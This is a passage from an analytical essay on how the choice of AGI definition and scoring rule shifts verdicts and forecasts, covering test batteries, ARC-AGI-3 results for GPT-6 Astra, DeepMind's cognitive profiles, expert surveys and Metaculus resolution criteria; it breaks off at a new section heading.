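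The other tests allow some errors. Several of the visual tests, including one on reading clocks, have a pass mark of 80%, so a system that misread one clock in six could still pass. Examiners are supposed to rephrase questions to check that a system hasn't memorised the answers, but the score mostly depends on accuracy rather than on whether the system succeeds every time. An agent that solved a problem in four runs out of five might therefore get the same mark as one that always solved it.

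### How one zero changes the verdict

GPT-5's total of 57% is the average of its ten domain scores. Under the minimum rule, its score is that of its weakest domain. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is a compromise between the two. It penalises uneven profiles, and a single zero makes the result zero. The table applies all three rules to GPT-5's profile, with each domain scored from 0 to 100%, and then to three variations of that profile.

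| Rule | GPT-5 | Without memory storage | With one point for memory storage | With the two long-term memory domains merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 63% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

By the average rule, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, while by the other two rules it is at 0%. Leaving out memory storage raises the average by only six points but the geometric mean by 58. The geometric mean would also jump from 0% to 49% if GPT-5 could retell a story after two days and do nothing else in that domain, though the average would rise by only one point. That ability is useful, but it is too narrow to justify a 49-point increase.

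Scores under the stricter rules also depend on how the domains are divided. Storing and retrieving memories could reasonably count as a single ability. GPT-5 would then get 20% for memory and no longer have a zero, without any change to the model. If hallucination were a separate domain, GPT-5 would have two zeros. Under the existing division, GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one, so the minimum and the geometric mean are zero for both models, although GPT-5 earned more than twice as many points.

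Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure that penalises weaknesses without depending on a single rule. It uses the generalised mean,

AGI_p = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati takes the average result for all values of p from −1 to 1. On an earlier version of the profiles, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, this measure gives it 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

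Most of GPT-5's fall comes from memory storage. Without that domain, Fourati's measure would give about 58% on the current profile. The formula also breaks down when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% in the paper instead of 0%. On the current profile, replacing zeros with one thousandth would give 31%, and one billionth would give 8%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of one thousandth from one billionth, so the result depends partly on a constant unrelated to GPT-5.

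Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Fourati points out that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability.

The idea behind the measure is more convincing than the numbers. Abilities depend on each other, so someone who can't form new memories will struggle with many jobs that mainly require other skills. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task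 builds on weeks of experience. The record grows as the work continues, and rereading it would eventually leave no time for new work.

The requirement could be expressed more simply as a pass mark for every domain. If the mark were 50%, GPT-5 would fail in five of the ten: both kinds of long-term memory, working memory, visual processing and speed. Even if its score for storing long-term memories were perfect instead of zero, it would still fail in four, so the verdict that it was not AGI doesn't depend on that score. Under any of the rules, a system can only score 100% if it has full marks in every domain. But the rules differ in how far from 100% they place a system that falls short, which matters a great deal to anyone using the score to make a forecast.

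### Arbitrary weights and human-centred tests

Equal weights are no more neutral than others. GPT-5's total would be 79% if the four abilities where it does best (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) shared 80 of the 100 points equally, and 46% if they shared only 20. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to reward breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

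Tests borrowed from psychology may be less informative about AI than about people. People who do well on Raven's matrices also tend to do well at other mental tasks, so an employer can learn a lot about an applicant from a short test. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this correlation may not hold for AI. A model could be excellent at the matrices and poor at everything they predict in people. Factor analysis may also miss abilities that nearly everyone has, because it relies on differences between people. Nearly every adult notices when an invoice continues on a second page, so psychologists have had little reason to test for this, but bookkeeping software might miss it.

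Developers can also train a model on questions like those in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way. To guard against this, they describe tasks instead of relying on a fixed list of questions, so an examiner can always write new ones. But two examiners who write different questions may give the same model different scores.

### Chollet's alternative

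In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it needed. He argued that a developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on a test of skill may reflect the developer's effort rather than the system's intelligence. If two trainee bookkeepers both reach 95% accuracy on unfamiliar software, one after 20 invoices and the other after 20,000, the first is better at learning, although they would get the same mark on a test at the end.

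*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, applies this idea to AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, with no more effort than they need. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that everyone has, so years of reading are less of an advantage.

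ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up or failed, just as METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, so the baseline is somewhat harder to match than a typical player's performance.

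Counting actions covers only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. It measures how much experience of a game a system needs, but not how much data its developers used beforehand, and it leaves out cost. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy, at electricity prices, to play one game, although it paid participants about $13 per game before bonuses.

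ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much the two approaches differ. Hendrycks and colleagues list it as related to their test of adaptation, which is worth one point out of 100. In that test, a player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Early frontier models could hardly play the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, both on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

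The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry only the notes it has written from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning between turns, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can continue to use earlier work.

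| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping its reasoning helped Astra more than any amount of extra thinking. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

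OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness understated what its models could do. It described a game in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role, since an eightfold improvement under the same conditions must come mostly from the model.

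Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra falls short of doing. But the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions for the people who set the baseline, because they didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move. A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

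With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

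ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. They also don't test whether a system remembers anything a week later, so we can't tell from Astra's score whether it would still get zero for memory storage in Hendrycks's battery.

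ARC Prize designs each test to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and replaces the test when models catch up. A forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, similarly describes ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar that its designers meant to encourage research, rather than as a test for AGI. On this view, a low score can show that a system isn't AGI, because an AGI could learn any skill a person can. A high score shows only that the system has closed one gap, which is a reason to keep introducing new tests, though critics may call this moving the goalposts.

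Another risk is that developers will train for the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results when they released models in 2025. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a company could still train it extensively on similar ones. The model's efficiency on the test would then partly reflect experience that the count of actions doesn't include.

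### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises earlier batteries, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. It proposes dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones.

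Evaluators would first test a system on a wide range of unpublished tasks, with an independent party checking the tasks and the results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. This would produce ten percentiles and no overall score, so no one would have to decide how much weight each faculty gets, although someone would still have to combine the tasks within each one.

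The DeepMind team nevertheless comes close to requiring a minimum score in every faculty. They write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence, and they regard a score below the human median as a significant weakness. But most people are below the median in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% would be. Scoring above the median in every faculty is therefore good evidence of generality, but requiring it would imply that most people lack general intelligence. A lower threshold, such as the 5th percentile, would be easier to defend, because about 60% of people would exceed it in all ten faculties if the faculties were unrelated, and more would if they were positively correlated.

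Scores under this scheme would also depend partly on a model's harness. The DeepMind team would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. The team admits this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator. A system that can search the web might also pass a history test without remembering any history. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by turning off search in their memory tests, while the DeepMind team would decide case by case.

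So far the profiles are hypothetical. According to Google's post introducing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the team found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the company launched a public competition in March 2026 to help fill them. It is also not yet known how much a weakness in a given faculty affects a system's work, so the team recommends testing systems on the actual job as well.

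Metacognition is the most promising part of the scheme for addressing the dispute about errors. The scheme makes self-monitoring one of ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give hallucination four points in 100. But the DeepMind team treats differences between repeated attempts at the same task as a source of uncertainty about a system's score. An evaluator could reduce that uncertainty by averaging over many attempts, and a system that alternated between very good and very bad answers might then score well above the human median. To find out whether the system was as dependable as a person, the evaluator would also have to compare the variation in its results with the variation in people's.

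## What expert surveys show about the effect of the definition

Unlike test batteries, which score existing systems, expert surveys collect forecasts of when a future system will meet a definition. Researchers can give different definitions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, which provides unusually direct evidence of how much the definition changes a forecast.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

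*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level", which they thought would provoke resistance or associate the survey with particular camps. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They also estimated how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years of HLMI and within 30 years.

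| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
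| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies and the earliest dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts in AI. Counting only their answers changes the HLMI date by ten years, which is small for a forecast of this kind. The choice of group matters more for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect it less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most cited authors gave that only a 50% chance.

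The question about superintelligence raised the standard of performance without adding professions. It asked about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", so a machine could qualify even if it did a few jobs very badly. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "most" meant. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. One expert wrote to them that he or she couldn't say what a "typical human" was, but eventually answered.

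The forecast also depends on the choice of average. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. Both figures exclude the seven respondents who answered "never".

### Four surveys with two definitions

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks some about HLMI in Grace's stricter sense, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others about full automation of labour, which means that someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

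| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 survey's sample and its date for full automation, 122 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) gives the full-automation dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The journal version of the 2023 survey (Korzekwa et al.) gives the 2023 HLMI date and puts it 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which implies 2060 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report in Portfolio, gives the dates from those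 results and the 2016 date for HLMI, but it has 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey.

These dates come from combining all the respondents' answers, so they don't represent a typical respondent. The post *2022 ai expert survey results* explains that AI Impacts infers a curve from each person's answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time, and then combines the curves. In 2016 it took the mean of the curves, so a date in the table can be the year by which half the respondents are nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived and the other half are nearly certain that it won't have. In 2022 the individual curves differed so much that almost every combination of date and probability had at least one respondent who endorsed it.

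The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading AI venues, and the later ones to researchers from six. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed the people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate matters mainly if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Korzekwa and his co-authors checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But according to Portfolio, the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

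None of this explains the gap between the two dates, since AI Impacts drew both groups from the same invited researchers. Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. In the 2024 survey alone, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 56 years later, a shift about three times as large.

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers brought forward their forecasts for both HLMI and full automation, and the gap between the two shrank from 77 years to 56. The gap grew in proportion, however. In 2016 researchers expected full automation to take 2.7 times as long as HLMI (122 years against 45), and in 2024 they expected it to take 4.1 times as long (74 years against 18).

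### Why occupations seem harder to automate than tasks

In 2023, respondents asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance by 2047, while the group asked about full automation of labour didn't give it the same chance until 2116. The order of these dates is odder than the size of the gap, because full automation should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a given occupation. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner. If machines can do all of these tasks, someone could automate the occupation.

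80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine a world in which AI is better at every task but people keep a few jobs, such as being priests. That would explain answers about when people will stop working, but the survey asked when machines could do the work. If a worshipper thinks only a human can properly hear a confession, then machines can't do that task better, and HLMI hasn't arrived either.

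A machine that does every task better than a worker will usually do the whole job better too, even though mistakes accumulate when tasks are strung together. This weakens another possible objection, that an occupation is more than a list of tasks and the gap is therefore partly a matter of reliability. If software gets 96% of entries right and a bookkeeper gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent, the software will complete 20 linked entries without a mistake 44% of the time and the bookkeeper 36%. The bookkeeper could still do better overall by noticing and repairing her mistakes, but then she is better than the software at the task of checking entries, so the software doesn't do every task better.

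Respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than this. An AI researcher may think of the short, self-contained problems she tests her models on, not of running an office for a year. On that reading, the definitions do describe different milestones, although a machine that could do only short tasks wouldn't meet AI Impacts' written definition of HLMI.

80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents may not be thinking carefully. Carelessness alone would make the answers noisy, but it wouldn't explain why the forecasts for occupations were later in all four surveys, so something in the questions must push hurried respondents in one direction. One possible cause is that people in the occupations group had to consider several specific jobs before they answered the question about all of them. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work has probably thought of many things that could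 go wrong for a machine, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind.

The surveys therefore changed more than the definition. To separate its effect from that of the preceding questions, AI Impacts could ask a third group about the same list of jobs and then about HLMI. If their answers were as late as those for full automation, the list would explain the gap between the two dates, whereas if they stayed near the usual date for HLMI, the word "occupation" would explain most of it.

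Each respondent also saw only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. People who compare several milestones seem to put them in a sensible order. Müller and Bostrom describe a survey by Baum and colleagues of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, who expected AI to have an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. However, the sample was tiny and consisted of enthusiasts.

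According to Portfolio, the latest survey report doesn't establish why the gap is so large, though it suggests that differences in the definitions and the question format may contribute. The logical relation between the milestones is a reason to doubt that differences in meaning justify most of the gap. More likely, many respondents hadn't settled on a date for either milestone, and the question affected which difficulties they thought about. If so, the later date shouldn't simply be discarded as a mistake, because listing particular jobs may have reminded people of real obstacles that they overlooked when answering the abstract question.

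AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions, treating them as being about the same thing. Its reanalysis of the 2023 data gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is more honest than quoting only 2047 or only 2116. But part of that 55-year range comes from the difference between the two questions, so advances in AI would not remove it.

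### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks the question in two forms, using the same definition of HLMI in both. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents give the year by which they think HLMI has a certain chance of existing, such as 50%. In the "fixed-years" version, they give the probability that HLMI will exist by a stated year.

People asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years have tended to give later forecasts than people asked for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers. If she thinks there is a 50% chance by 2050, she should answer "2050" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 2050. One possible reason for the difference is that a respondent asked about a near date starts by thinking HLMI probably won't arrive by then and doesn't raise her estimate far enough.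 A respondent asked to name a year has to imagine that HLMI arrives and think about when.

Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date of 2040, and AI Impacts' survey three or four years later gave 2061. The 21-year difference doesn't isolate the effect of AI Impacts' stricter definition, because the surveys asked different people and averaged the answers differently. Müller and Bostrom also used only fixed-probability questions, whereas AI Impacts used fixed-year questions as well.

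### A demanding definition in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

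The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote the year 2050 often leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shifts the date by more than the five-year change in the AI Impacts survey between 2023 and 2024.

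The panel's mixture of professions may explain its late date better than the Institute's definition does. AI Impacts' HLMI is harder to reach in most respects, since it includes every task, even physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for it, although they answered 16 months before the panel. The Institute ignores physical work and allows machines to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Its limit on cost also makes little difference if, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the price of running a given system falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that costs five times as much as human labour would match its cost within about 14 months. The Institute's definition is clearly more demanding only in its comparator, the 90th percentile.

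The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. Panellists who think AGI has arrived may be in the minority for years, just as researchers disagree today. An earlier question about the panel's future views had a similar problem. According to *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a forum post, the Institute asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say progress had been rapid, then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she is certain they will be wrong. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it still depends on future panellists' judgment.

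A poll that used a looser definition got very different results. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. Of the researchers, 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% said the same of superintelligence, which the poll defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields.

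Comparing the poll with the Institute's panel can't show how much of the difference comes from the definition, because the poll was small and took place five months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. But the 22% and 6% figures come from the same poll, so the difference between them at least shows that some researchers who think AGI exists distinguish it from superintelligence.

### Changing one requirement at a time

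The best example of a survey that changed only the threshold is *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do different shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the predicted wait.

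The median respondent also thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks, and would be able to do 60% in ten years. On these figures, the share that AI can't do falls from 40% after ten years to 10% after 25 and 1% after 50, halving about every seven and a half years. If the pattern continued, reaching 99.9% would take another 25 years, and AI would never be able to do every task. Nobody in the survey made that prediction, but it shows why definitions that require "every" task can produce such late and unstable dates, because the dates depend on the last few tasks, about which respondents know least.

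None of these surveys varied the reliability requirement by itself. The closest any came was a question about METR's software tasks in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would achieve 80% success on tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. METR had already estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success. So the median expert thought that going from 50% to 80% success on eight-hour tasks would take about four years.

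METR's past results suggest a much shorter wait. Its 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, and both have doubled about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach 80% success 14 to 18 months after reaching 50%. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have worked out what the trend implied. They also predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR published one of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The precise definition made it possible to check the experts' forecasts, though it does not seem to have made them accurate.

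A proper experiment would give randomly chosen groups the same tasks, comparator and cost limit, and vary only how often the system has to succeed. One group's question wouldn't mention reliability. The other groups' questions would require success in 80% of repeated attempts at each task, in 99%, or as often as a skilled worker succeeds. If people who saw no requirement gave about the same dates as those who saw 80%, they had probably assumed a similar requirement. If their dates were closer to those for the skilled worker, most researchers would already take "as well as a human" to imply human reliability, even when the definition doesn't mention it.

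Such an experiment would need many respondents because researchers disagree so much. If their answers, measured in years from now, typically differ by a factor of three either way, the experiment would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a requirement that makes the wait 25% longer. All four versions together would need roughly the whole of AI Impacts' latest sample. The experiment should also ask about a milestone a few years away, because an extra 15 months would be easier to detect in forecasts of about four years than in forecasts of about 40, where the disagreement between respondents would hide it.

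Respondents should then see another group's version and have a chance to revise their first answer, because that answer alone doesn't show how much reliability they had assumed. Someone who wrote 2035 without a reliability requirement might also write 2035 for 99% success because she had assumed near-perfect reliability from the start. Someone else who gave the same first answer might realise that she had been imagining a system that works only most of the time.

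## How forecasting questions and models turn a definition into a date

A survey respondent can answer using a vague definition, but a forecasting site must eventually announce whether an event has happened. It therefore needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding this. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has two long-running questions about AGI: when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and when the first "general AI system" will. For each question, a single system must meet all four conditions.

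A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had a grander title but much the same conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, from February 2026, both reproduce the harder question's conditions. Manifold is a site where people bet play money.

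| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects |
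| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Comparator | A typical college-educated person, who should find all of this easy | At least some people |

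The single-system requirement excludes a bundle of specialised programs such as MIRI's "Kludge AI". The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it plays a game. The human benchmark in the easier question is higher than it may seem, since three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

### Where the conditions require reliability

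Both questions use the word "reliably" only for the Turing test, and the harder one requires just one successful demonstration, both for that test and for the model car. If a machine passes such a Turing test one time in ten, a developer who runs the test twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass. Metaculus's administrators can reject a badly designed test, which might prevent this, but the written condition is closer to pass@k (at least one success in k tries) than to pass^k (success in all k tries).

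The programming condition is stricter in that it counts only the system's first answer to each problem, so a developer can't generate a hundred programs and submit the best. But it still measures accuracy rather than reliability.

The two copies differ on whether the system needs a minimum score in every subject. Manifold's copy, which is apparently older, requires at least 75% in each subject as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's copy requires only the average. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 25% in the last, by guessing at random on multiple-choice questions, would average 90.8% and pass under Longterm Wiki's wording but not Manifold's. People who look only at the headline date would not notice that the minimum had been dropped.

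### How the forecasts have moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median date. In 2020 the median for the harder question was about fifty years away, and by December 2024 it was 2031. The table shows the more recent medians.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
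| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The August 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Over the next eleven months, the median date for that question moved 16 months further into the future, although AI models were improving quickly. Forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would soon try all four tests on one system and publish the result, since they can hardly have thought that the abilities were getting further away. Between July and October 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the median date moved almost a year earlier, and the one for the harder question nearly two years earlier.

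The robot requirement is probably the main reason for the gap between the two questions. Answering exam questions and writing short programs are among the things language models do best, but assembling a model car requires a robot that can use its hands. The two-hour conversation with hostile judges is also harder than the Loebner contest. Metaculus forecasters were very uncertain about both dates in June 2026 and still were in October, when the 25th to 75th percentile range for the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

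For the easier question, the range began on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. The answer to the question is the day someone publicly describes a system that judges later accept, so forecasters may have thought that such a system already existed. Some may also not have updated their forecasts.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, and in October 2026 the median was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added, and far fewer people answered this question. But the order makes sense if forecasters expect AI to surpass people at intellectual work before a robot can assemble a model car.

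### What happens when the criteria age

The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, so someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent test. The original SAT condition required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can hardly check that limit for a model trained on much of the Internet, and a later wording omits it.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that models had met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions. A newer model can presumably meet the three that Mollick counted, but this still has to be demonstrated.

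People disagree about which condition is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is, because it is the only condition where someone actively tries to make the system fail. One person bet no on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

The question stays open until all four conditions are met. If a system had an 80% chance of meeting each condition by a certain date, and the chances were independent, it would have a 41% chance of meeting all four. The last condition may also have little to do with general intelligence. Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, so an Atari game from 1984 may not be much of an obstacle, although, unlike ARC Prize's games, it requires quick reactions. But AI companies have little commercial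 reason to test their systems on it.

Developers could also settle either question with a credible statement that an existing system meets the conditions. OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived with Astra doesn't settle either one, because it doesn't include a claim that Astra can explore all 24 rooms or build the car.

### Marcus's two sets of tasks

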